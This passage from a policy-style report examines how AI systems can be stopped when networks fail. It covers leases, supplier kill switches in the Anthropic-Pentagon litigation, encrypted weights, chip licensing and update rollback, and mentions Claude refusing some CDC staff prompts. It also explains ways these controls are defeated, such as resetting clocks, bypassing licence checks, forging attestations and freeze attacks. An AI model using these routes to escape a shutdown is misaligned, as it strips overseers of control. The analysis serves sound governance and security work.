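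But whichever rule the hospital publishes will attract the attackers who benefit from it. If the agents keep running during a cut, someone who has taken control of them and wants to keep them running has a reason to cut the link. A cut would then be stronger evidence that something was wrong. The hospital therefore has to consider which attack it could better survive. For agents that write prescriptions, a night of typing notes by hand is easier to survive than a night of wrong doses under an attacker's control. A ventilator, however, should keep working through any network cut, since stopping it could kill the patient within minutes.

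The hospital can often avoid an all-or-nothing choice by withdrawing the system's powers in stages. Airbus airliners do this when sensors or computers fail. Their flight controls drop from "normal law", in which software stops the pilots from stalling the aircraft, to simpler modes with fewer protections. A jammer gains much less from triggering the first stage than from switching everything off. The drawback is that a faulty system keeps some of its powers for longer, so the stages have to remove the most dangerous ones first.

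A simpler backup reduces *D*, which makes halting less disruptive and jamming less rewarding. The backup could be an earlier model, a conventional program or paper forms. It has to be independent of the link and of the system it replaces. A backup that runs in the supplier's cloud would fail when the link was cut.

People on site can also decide what the system should do, as the officers in the Perimeter bunker and the submarine commanders were meant to. They can get information that the servers lack, such as whether a digger outside cut the cable. But they may be out of practice. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. The crew had full authority and an aircraft that could still fly, but they misread the situation and stalled it. It hit the sea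 a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Staff who have to take over from an AI system need regular practice without it.

Finally, different functions can follow different rules, just as the pharmacy door has different rules for people entering and leaving. This is probably the best reply because it lets the hospital stop functions that are dangerous to leave running while keeping those that are dangerous to interrupt. It fails if all the functions share one set of credentials, because the records system then can't distinguish a summary request from a change of dose.

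### A hospital's rules for a cut

The table splits the work at one hospital site into three functions. The figures are again illustrative, and *q* is assumed to rise to 1% for each function when the network is cut.

| Function | *H*, harm per hour if faulty | *D*, loss per hour if halted needlessly | Halt if *q* exceeds | Rule during a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to patients' records | $5 million | $20,000 | 0.4% | Stop when the ten-minute lease ends |
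| Summarising notes for staff | $100,000 | $10,000 | 9% | Continue for up to eight hours |
| Warning of drug allergies | $50,000 | $200,000 | 80% | Continue throughout |

The calculation implies that the agents should stop writing as soon as the link fails. Letting them continue for the ten minutes of the lease costs about $5,000 more on average, a sixth of the hourly difference between running and halting. That may be worth paying to avoid stopping and restarting ten servers every time a router reboots. Brief cuts are also much weaker evidence of an attack than long ones, so *q* is probably below 1% in the first few minutes.

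After ten minutes, the agents could prepare drafts instead of writing to the records. A site produces 3,600 entries an hour, so if a nurse needs 20 seconds to check each draft, checking them all would take 20 nurses. That would recreate Waymo's backlog, with nurses in place of the remote workers. But if only one entry in 20 concerns medication, one nurse could check those 180 an hour against the original prescriptions while the other 3,420 wait. When the link returns, the group can release the waiting drafts if the supplier has found nothing wrong and delete them if it has. The harm from a wrong guess about the cut would then mostly be delay.

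The drafts need to be kept in storage that gives the agents no route to the records system. Otherwise, a program that automatically empties the queue could deliver the drafts while the network is cut.

Summaries can continue for longer because a doctor reads them before acting. Their *H* is low only while doctors still look at the original notes. If doctors have stopped, a summary with the wrong unit is nearly as dangerous as a wrong entry, and the eight-hour limit is too long.

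A conventional program inside the hospital should handle allergy warnings instead of the language model. It can compare each prescription with the patient's recorded allergies, and it can keep running without a lease however long the network is cut. This also makes the model easier to halt, because nobody has to weigh the risk of wrong doses if it keeps running against the loss of allergy warnings if it stops.

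Keeping a function running during a network cut, like restarting one, needs tighter control than stopping it. The group could give each site a single-use extension that allows four more hours of summaries but never restores the ability to write. A cut-off site could then produce summaries for at most just over 12 hours.

Under these rules, a criminal who jams the link for a night can delay the paperwork and occupy one nurse at each site. The group could test whether staff can cope by disconnecting one hospital for an hour on a quiet morning, with the supplier standing by and a way to reconnect at once.

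## Model weights on the customer's own machines

The supplier has no part in these rules for a network cut because the weights are on the hospital group's own servers. Once a supplier gives up custody of the weights, the customer has to stop, monitor and update the model. A stop order can then fail even when the network is working, because whoever receives it may decide not to obey.

### From government clouds to published weights

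Suppliers give up custody of model weights to different degrees. In an isolated government cloud, a cloud company or contractor runs the machines on a network reserved for government users. The Pentagon has used Anthropic's Claude Gov models this way since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

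Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped is a set of servers and software that customers can install in their own buildings. Google designed it to stay disconnected permanently and has offered its Gemini models on it since August 2025. Microsoft sells some AI services, mainly for speech, translation and reading documents, as containers, software packages that customers run on their own servers. One version connects to Microsoft for billing, and the other runs offline. Developers such as Meta go further and publish weights for anyone to download.

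| Arrangement | What the supplier receives | When the licence or contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | No prompts and no risk scores | The government has to remove the model |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | Nothing, unless staff carry it out | Google can withhold updates but can't send a command to stop |
| Microsoft container, connected | Usage counts for billing, but not the customer's text | The container stops answering once Microsoft's billing service no longer accepts it |
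| Microsoft container, offline | Nothing over the network; the container saves usage records locally | The licence file expires and no longer runs the container |
| Published weights | Nothing | Every copy keeps working |

Microsoft's billing check works like a lease. If the connected container can't reach the billing service, it tries ten times, 10 to 15 minutes apart, and then stops answering. At a hospital site, agents that depended on such a container could make 6,000 to 9,000 more entries after the network was cut. Microsoft sells the offline version by the year, so a customer who has just renewed could run it for about 12 months, enough for 31.5 million entries. Both figures assume that the customer doesn't tamper with the check, and whether they can depends on how chips and encryption protect it.

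Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence that requires users to delete them if Meta ends the licence over a breach, but Meta has no way to check who still has a copy. In 2023 it gave the first version only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. Takedown requests could remove copies from websites, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

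### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best public evidence on what a supplier can still do when its model runs on machines it doesn't control comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two bans, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

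Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". A supplier with that power could endanger troops.

Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment. The government did not rebut this, and Judge Rita Lin, who decided the case on 27 August, found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do so. A deployed model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. The company has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving.

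Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts either. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't access the scores, and the program that records them can't intervene. The two bans were therefore purely contractual. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no technical way to notice or prevent it.

Most of these facts come from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector business, and Lin mentions no independent inspection of the machines. But the government had access to the systems and a strong motive to find a back door, and it offered no evidence of one. It eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This is strong evidence that Anthropic had no back door into this deployment, though it doesn't show that every supplier of isolated systems has given up remote access.

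A supplier still influences a model after losing remote access, because it trained the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the agency's staff. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. A model that refuses a task because of its training will also refuse it on an air-gapped server, without any instruction from the supplier.

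This point mattered in a second case. Hegseth had also relied on a 2018 procurement law, and challenges under that law go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The court asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Jones Walker, a law firm, noted that Lin had sided with Anthropic on this factual question, and predicted that the technical case for the second designation would fail if the appeals court read the record the same way. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

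On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Anthropic had said it had no kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). A customer can keep a delivered model indefinitely but must return to the supplier for a better one.

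The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it applies even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

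On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings.

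According to Michael's account in Lin's order, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. If the Pentagon had accepted that condition, a jammed telephone line would have kept it from getting permission, but the model would have continued to answer.

The order also shows how long customers take to remove a model themselves. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's personnel office announced that it had blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into its own systems, gave its departments 180 days.

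### Should the supplier be able to withdraw a model?

The argument for giving the supplier a switch runs as follows:

1. A powerful model can do serious harm through a fault or misuse.
2. Some faults and misuse come to light only after delivery.
3. The supplier often learns of them first, because it knows the model best and hears from many customers.
4. The customer may not stop the model in time, either because it doesn't know of the problem or because stopping would cost it money.
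5. The supplier must therefore be able to withdraw the model without the customer's help.

Remote withdrawal can work well even when the people holding the equipment would refuse to give it up. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where the thieves found that it had been locked remotely.

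The claim that the supplier learns of problems first is weakest where the customer has the most complete control of the model. Anthropic would probably be the last to hear of misuse on a classified network, since it sees neither prompts nor risk scores. A supplier is much better placed to discover a fault like the hospital's dosage error, because another customer running the same version may report it.

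A remote switch is also a target for attackers. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the network that managed customers' modems for Viasat's KA-SAT satellite service. They used ordinary management commands to overwrite part of the modems' memory, which knocked tens of thousands of modems offline. The operator of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe lost remote contact with them, though the turbines kept turning.

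Suppose the hospital's supplier has 50 customers with four hospitals each, and that halting agents that are working properly costs each hospital $20,000 an hour, the illustrative figure used earlier. A criminal who jams one hospital's link does $20,000 of damage an hour. A criminal who steals the supplier's shutdown switch can halt the agents at all 200 hospitals and do $4 million of damage an hour. The supplier could require several signatures for a large shutdown, but that would delay a shutdown that is really needed.

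Governments can use the switch too. A US order, for example, led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order's practical effect "a global kill switch" and argued that Congress should set standards and a process for such powers. A hospital outside the US that accepts a US supplier's switch therefore also accepts some control by the US government.

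If a model is so dangerous that its supplier must be able to withdraw it, an off switch on the customer's server is a poor safeguard, because the customer may be able to disable it. It would be safer for the supplier to keep the weights and sell only access, though this may be a stricter policy than supporters of the switch want. Because nobody can recall published weights, there is also good reason not to publish those of the most dangerous models.

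### Should an operator depend on somebody else's switch?

The operator's argument starts from the harm that stopping can do:

1. The sudden loss of some systems can kill people.
2. Whoever holds a remote switch may use it by mistake, in a dispute or under a legal order, or may lose control of it to an attacker.
3. The operator can't be sure in advance that none of this will happen.
4. The operator of such a system must therefore not depend on a switch that somebody else holds.

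In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a broader version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. Thayer objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". On this view, a contract term can be a threat even if the supplier has no technical means to enforce it.

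The Viasat attack showed that a remote off switch is a real danger, but a customer whose model has no such switch still depends on the supplier for new versions. The Pentagon already had a model that nobody outside could turn off, and the D.C. Circuit still upheld its fear of relying on Anthropic for the next version. Testing each version before use helps, though a test can miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. A second supplier, or an older program that can do the essential work, protects the operator if someone switches the model off or the supplier refuses to provide a new one. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which suggests that the Pentagon was less dependent on Claude than Michael's memorandum implied.

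The operator's argument also assumes that the operator should be running the system. A criminal gang with a stolen model could make the same complaint about a remote switch. For a hospital or an army, the issue is how much an outsider should trust the operator's judgement about its own machines, which the three premises don't establish.

US procurement law currently favours the operator. The D.C. Circuit's majority read "deny" to mean only "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association. Under that reading, a supplier that kept a remote switch purely for safety, and was willing to use it, would presumably also count as a supply chain risk, which gives companies that want to sell to the Pentagon a legal reason not to build one.

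The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most deployments have some functions that are safe to interrupt. A hospital could let the supplier stop agents from writing to patients' records while keeping sole control of allergy warnings. The arguments conflict when a system is dangerous both to leave running and to stop, as a weapon's targeting software may be in battle.

### A stop held by the operator

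In a common compromise, the customer controls the off switch and the supplier has the right to request a shutdown. The supplier sends a signed warning by every available route, including telephone and courier, and the contract requires on-site staff to halt the model and confirm the shutdown. This leaves no remote switch for an attacker to steal, and it still works when the network is cut, as long as one warning gets through.

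Asking the customer's staff to halt the servers is slower than sending a direct command. If the supplier needs 15 minutes to reach the hospital group's duty manager, who takes 20 minutes to decide and five to halt the servers, the group's agents make another 9,600 entries in those 40 minutes. They would make 140 if the halt took 35 seconds. The group can shorten the delay by deciding in advance that staff must act on a genuine warning before debating it.

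The compromise fails if the operator is unwilling. The hospital's threshold for halting was a 0.4% chance of a fault, on the assumption that faulty agents do $5 million of harm an hour. But patients would suffer most of that harm. If the hospital itself would bear only a tenth of it, its own threshold is

20,000 ÷ (500,000 + 20,000), or about 3.8%.

If the chance of a fault is 1%, the hospital would save money by ignoring the warning, even though halting would be better for everyone combined. A supplier that is liable for harm to patients but loses nothing when the hospital halts has the opposite bias, and will ask for a halt even when it only slightly suspects a fault.

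A contract can correct both. In this example, the hospital expects to lose $5,000 an hour by running and $19,800 by halting, so a penalty of more than $14,800 an hour for ignoring a warning would change its decision. Making the supplier pay for needless halts would discourage false alarms. Neither payment would have much effect on an army in wartime or on someone using published weights in secret. The supplier can refuse them the next version, but they can keep using the one they have.

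A deceived operator is harder to protect, because the switch works but nobody knows to use it. An attacker could block the supplier's warning, or let it through and then forge a message saying the problem is solved. Staff should therefore require the same signature for an all-clear as for a warning, and leave the agents halted if they can't check it. An attacker could also forge a warning to make the hospital stop its agents. Staff can detect this by checking the signature or calling the supplier back on a known number, but the call may not go through during a cut. Since a needless halt does less harm here than a missed one, staff should probably block the agents' writes first and then check the warning.

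Staff may also believe they have stopped a system that is still running, because the control screen gets its information from the servers that run the system, and those may be faulty or under an attacker's control. Checking the records system is more reliable, because it runs separately and would show any new entries from the agents. An outside inspector could also check it, which would help catch a hospital that only pretends to comply.

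No inspector can show that a customer has deleted every copy of the weights. Staff may have left one on a backup disk without knowing it, and a dishonest customer could hide one. The supplier can confirm that 40 known servers have stopped, but it has to take the customer's word that no others are running the model.

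## Licences enforced by chips and encrypted weights

The supplier would not have to take the customer's word if hidden copies of the model stopped working without fresh permission. The hospital's ten-minute lease can't do this, because it only works if the server administrators leave the check alone. A supplier or regulator that expects tampering needs a check that the machine's owner can't easily remove.

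### Licence files

Software companies have long used licence files to sell programs to customers without internet access. The supplier lists in the file what the customer may run and until when, then signs it with a private key. The program verifies the signature with the matching public key and checks the expiry date against the machine's clock. Neither step uses the network, so if the network is cut, the program keeps working until the licence expires.

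Cisco's *Modern Air-Gapped Mission-Critical Networks* describes two such licences for routers on isolated networks. The first typically lasts three years and requires the customer's staff to make a single manual exchange with Cisco's licensing service. The second activates every feature for the life of the hardware. Cisco presents this as an advantage, since its customers want equipment that Cisco can't reach or influence.

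These licence terms are far too long for the hospital's agents. Under a three-year licence, the agents at one site could make about 95 million entries before it expired, and a permanent licence sets no limit on how long they could keep running.

Many programs that renew their licences online keep working for a grace period after a renewal fails. Microsoft's connected container keeps retrying for about two hours, which amounts to a grace period. The grace period adds to the stop bound, so a model with a 30-day licence and seven days' grace can run for up to 37 days after the supplier decides to stop renewing the licence.

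The signature keeps customers from writing their own licences, but the program that reads the licence is still on their machine. Someone with full control of that machine could turn back its clock, alter the program so that it skips the check, or restore a saved copy of the whole machine from a day when the licence was valid. They could also load the weights with other software, because the weights are just a file of numbers. A licence file is therefore unlikely to stop a thief. It works mainly on customers who intend to keep to the contract, which probably includes most hospitals.

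### Encrypted weights

If the supplier encrypts the weights, the file is useless without the key. But the server needs the key to run the model, and an owner who can read the server's memory can copy the key. So the supplier has to keep it inside a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated area of a processor. Sharma's design for medical AI also uses one. The processor encrypts this area's memory so that even an administrator can't read it. The AI chips need similar protection because they hold the weights while the model runs.

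The server obtains the key, and later loses it, as follows:

1. The server loads the supplier's inference program into the protected area, and the processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the program.
2. The supplier's key service sends a random number. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint with a private key that its manufacturer built in. Engineers call this signed evidence attestation, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing old evidence.
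3. The key service checks the signature, the fingerprint and the hospital's licence. If all three are in order, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that protected area can open.
4. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.
5. When the lease ends, the program erases the key and the decrypted weights, unless the key service has renewed the lease.

If the hospital removes the expiry check from the program, the fingerprint changes and the key service refuses to send the key.

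When the link fails, a server that already has its key keeps running until the lease ends and then stops. A server that is still starting up can load the program and sign its evidence, but it can't send the evidence to the key service, so the weights stay encrypted. Operators may overlook that a server that restarts during a network cut has to request its key again, even if its lease had hours left, because protected memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A storm that brings down both the electricity and the network would leave the hospital without the model even after its generators had started.

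The hospital could avoid this by running a key service on site. Like an on-site source of heartbeats, that service would need its own lease from outside, and the supplier would have to put it in a protected area too.

The last step also needs a clock that the owner can't adjust. Some recent processors give the protected area a counter of elapsed time that the rest of the machine can't change. Restarting the machine resets the counter but also erases the key, so the owner can't gain time that way.

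Attestation is already in commercial use. NVIDIA offers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in which a program on each server collects measurements from the AI chips. The chips sign the measurements, and a remote NVIDIA service compares them with the values expected for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It covers NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not the older Hopper generation, which the service can only monitor. The program on the server is read-only, so a failed check only produces a report, which somebody else has to act on. During a network cut, the remote service receives no measurements and can't return a result.

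### What a broken chip gives away

Protected hardware keeps out remote attackers much better than it keeps out people who can open the server. In October 2025 university researchers attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, including a key that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations for an unprotected computer, and the key service would then send that computer the decryption key. Intel and AMD both treat attacks of this kind as out of scope for their designs.

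One success is enough, because the attacker can copy the decrypted weights to any number of machines. If each of the supplier's 50 customers has a 1% chance a year of someone extracting the weights, the chance that somebody does so within a year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

The key service can refuse machines whose signing keys have leaked, but it can't recover weights that have already been taken. Encrypted weights therefore enforce a lease well against a hospital that might be careless or an agent that has taken over the server's operating system, but poorly against a government with a laboratory.

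### Chips that count their own use

Encryption also can't restrict the use of weights that have already been published. A regulator could still limit their use through the chips, since a large model needs many of them. Researchers have proposed offline licensing, in which an AI chip works only with a current licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could add by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip.

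Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that specifies one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. When the chip starts, it checks for a licence that has a valid signature, names that chip and has a higher number than any it has used before. It records the number, adds the allowance to a meter, and reduces the meter with each clock cycle. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no further computation. A less strict design could slow the chip instead, but a slowed model can still make errors, such as confusing milligrams with micrograms.

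Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in 7.7 days.

Metering a chip's use avoids the need for a trustworthy clock, which a chip cut off from the network doesn't have. The meter counts something the chip produces whenever it works. An owner might still tamper with the wiring to make the meter run slow, so Petrie suggests comparing several readings and cancelling the rest of the allowance if the readings differ.

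The record of used licences is easier to attack. If the chip kept it in ordinary flash memory, the owner could save a copy, use up a licence and then restore the copy, making the licence look unused. Petrie would store the record in eFuses, microscopic links that a chip can burn out but never repair, so the count can only go up. The same kind of one-way counter can hold the oldest firmware version the chip will accept, so the owner can't reinstall older firmware that lacks the licence check. NVIDIA's public description of its widely used H100 chip implies that it has this protection.

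Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of spare eFuse bits. If each licence burns one bit, 100 bits would last a little over three months with daily licences and about eight years with 30-day licences. Chip licences are therefore unlikely to guarantee that a system stops within minutes of losing its network connection. A chip without secure memory could instead send the regulator a new request containing random data each time it starts, but it would need a reply after every restart.

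A licence is a signed file, so staff can carry it across an air gap on a memory stick. The chips' owner collects their identification numbers and sends them to the regulator from another computer. If each of the group's 40 servers has eight AI chips, one set of licences is 320 small files. A thief couldn't use them on other chips. The regulator can stop the chips by issuing no more licences, which doesn't require anyone to carry anything across the air gap.

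### A 30-day allowance

Suppose the hospital's chips run at 1.5 billion cycles a second when busy and 0.3 billion when idle, and are busy half the time. Each chip uses about 2.33 × 10¹⁵ cycles in 30 days, so the regulator grants each chip that many. A chip with an allowance of *A* cycles that uses an average of *c* cycles a second runs for *A*/*c* seconds.

The table shows how long a fresh licence lasts at one site. The agents make an average of one entry a second in normal use, and two if the chips are always busy.

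| Use of the chips | Time until they halt | Entries in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Busy all the time | 18 days | 3.1 million |
| Busy half the time | 30 days | 2.6 million |
| Switched on but idle | 90 days | None |

Heavy use shortens the stop bound, so the harder out-of-control agents work the chips, the sooner the chips halt. This helps less against an owner who is willing to wait, because idling lengthens the bound. After 80 idle days, a chip would still have enough cycles for two days of constant work, in which the site's agents could make about 346,000 entries.

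In Petrie's minimal version, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence, so the owner can't save it for later by switching the chip off. But licences that haven't been loaded onto the chip don't expire, so an owner could store several and use them long after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that the chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

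That rule conflicts with what a hospital needs during a network cut. If a power failure erases the current licence on its second day, the hospital loses 28 days of permission and needs a spare. One spare licence per chip seems a reasonable compromise, though it can double the time before the chips halt. Even without spares, the site could make millions of entries, compared with 605 under a ten-minute lease. Chip licensing is better suited to stolen or smuggled chips, whose owners would never agree to a lease, than to a dosage error in a hospital.

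### A supervisor in the same box

A Petrie licence also cannot stop just one program, because it turns the whole chip on or off. If the regulator withheld licences over the dosage error, the chips would stop running every other program as well, including any that read X-rays.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, proposes a more selective mechanism called FlexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a tamper-proof box containing an AI chip and a small second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The second processor could, for example, enforce a limit on total computation or a licence for a particular use. It could also prove that the owner had followed the rules without revealing what the owner was computing.

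Because both processors are in one box, a network cut can't separate them, and the rules stay in force. In principle, a FlexHEG could block the faulty version of the hospital's model while the chip continued its other work. But somebody would first have to deliver a rule against that version, over the link or by hand. A lease on each version would avoid the need to deliver such a rule.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls FlexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building FlexHEGs into new chips, retrofitting existing chips, and changing only firmware or software. Retrofits could be in use sooner, but an added box is presumably easier to remove than a circuit inside the chip.

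### The objections

NVIDIA, which would have to build much of this, opposes putting kill switches in its chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure in equipment that includes medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

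The argument is strongest against chips that obey an outside stop command, since attackers could steal that command just as they could steal the supplier's remote switch. Petrie's chips accept no such command, so an attacker who knocked out the licensing service would not stop any chips immediately. The regulator would have days or weeks to restore the service before most chips' licences ran out. An attacker who stole the regulator's signing key could issue extra licences and keep chips running that should stop. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three.

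Those replies don't cover mistakes in the mechanism itself. A bug in the meter could halt a whole generation of chips, including the hospital's, and signatures wouldn't prevent it. Independent testing and rewards for people who report flaws, both of which Petrie recommends, would reduce the risk. Air-gapped chips are also the last to receive repairs, so a regulator could withhold a chip's next licence until attestation showed that the owner had installed the new firmware.

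Loss of trust is harder to answer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in 2025 over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any, but the suspicion alone caused trouble with a large customer country. Petrie points out that licensing could also open markets, if governments allowed sales of licensed chips to buyers they would otherwise refuse. Buyers abroad would still depend on the government issuing the licences, and a published design would show them only what the chip does, not how that government will use it.

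A manufacturer can offer a firmware update for chips it has already sold, but it can't install one on a disconnected machine whose owner refuses. Petrie would make the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. That would give cloud companies a strong reason to comply, but it wouldn't give one to a smuggler who already has enough chips.

Physical tampering is a smaller problem for licences enforced by chips than for encrypted weights. Someone who defeats the meter on one chip has to repeat the work on the next, whereas decrypted weights can spread from a single machine. Petrie is mainly concerned about attacks that would work cheaply on thousands of chips.

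### Where the law and the hardware stand

In April 2024 Petrie estimated that a robust firmware version would take about six months to develop. NVIDIA has not adopted the idea. In December 2025 it repeated that its chips have no kill switches, and said the software that became Fleet Intelligence was optional and could not change how a chip runs.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that had been optional, as a check against smuggling. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

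Congress is also focusing on where chips are. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed, but Congress had yet to pass the package. The other two bills would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines. As Faisal describes them, none of the three would make a chip stop working when a licence expired.

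A House committee's March version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It allows mechanisms in hardware, firmware or software, or physical ones such as "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the visits should be random, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

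The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this.

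Under the strictest option in the bill, a chip reports its location. One way to check the report is to time the chip's reply to a query, since no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the query, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip without a connection can't reply at all, so a smuggled chip kept offline looks the same as one in a hospital with a broken cable, and an inspector has to visit to tell them apart.

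## Returning to an earlier model and undoing what was done

Once an inspector arrives or somebody repairs the cable, the hospital can learn that its model is faulty and stop it. It then needs to restore a working version and correct the entries the faulty one wrote. Engineers call both "rollback". Even a cut-off hospital can restore an earlier version if it has prepared. Correcting the entries is harder, because staff have to find each wrong one, and some effects can't be reversed.

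### How a server decides which release is current

Suppliers sign their releases so that servers won't install files from anyone else. But a signature shows who approved a release, not whether the supplier still approves of it. In August 2008 an attacker broke into a signing system at Red Hat, a Linux company, and used it to sign malicious versions of a remote-login program. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that customers' machines then had no secure way to stop trusting those packages.

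Their remedy, The Update Framework (TUF), divides the signing among four roles. The table uses the role names in the current specification.

| Role | What it signs | How long a signature should last |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that each role may use | Up to several years |
| Targets | The list of available files, with a digital fingerprint of each | Until the next release is due |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the lists | A little longer than the usual gap between changes |
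| Timestamp | A short statement of which snapshot is the latest | A day or two, or less |

To check for an update, a server downloads the timestamp file and verifies its signature, version number and expiry date. If there is a new snapshot, the server downloads that and then the new list of files, with similar checks each time. It then downloads the model's weights and compares their fingerprint with the one in the list. Only the timestamp key has to be on a machine connected to the network. An attacker who steals that key can't install anything without also obtaining the snapshot and targets keys. The supplier can also require several people to sign for the most important roles.

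Two of the attacks that TUF defends against matter most during a partition. In a rollback attack, an attacker offers the server an old release with the supplier's genuine signature, to bring back a flaw the supplier has since fixed. The server prevents this by recording the version numbers it has accepted and rejecting lower ones. In a freeze attack, an attacker hides a new release so that the server keeps the old one.

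A network cut keeps a client from learning about new releases, as a freeze attack does, but it is easier to notice because downloads fail. In a freeze attack, the attacker replays old files that carry valid signatures and show no new release. The Update Framework's specification limits how long this works by requiring the client to abandon the update and report a possible freeze attack once the timestamp file has expired. When Samuel and colleagues examined the update systems of 2010, none used signed files to show that update information was recent, and Ubuntu's had no protection against freeze attacks.

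Samuel and colleagues call withdrawing a key by notice "explicit revocation" and letting trust expire "implicit revocation". Explicit revocation has the same weakness as a stop order, because a freeze attack can hide the notice. Implicit revocation works like a lease, in that trust ends unless it is renewed.

TUF only controls what a server installs, so a faulty model already in place keeps running after every file has expired, unless the hospital links the expiry to the agents' lease.

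### Going back under a higher number

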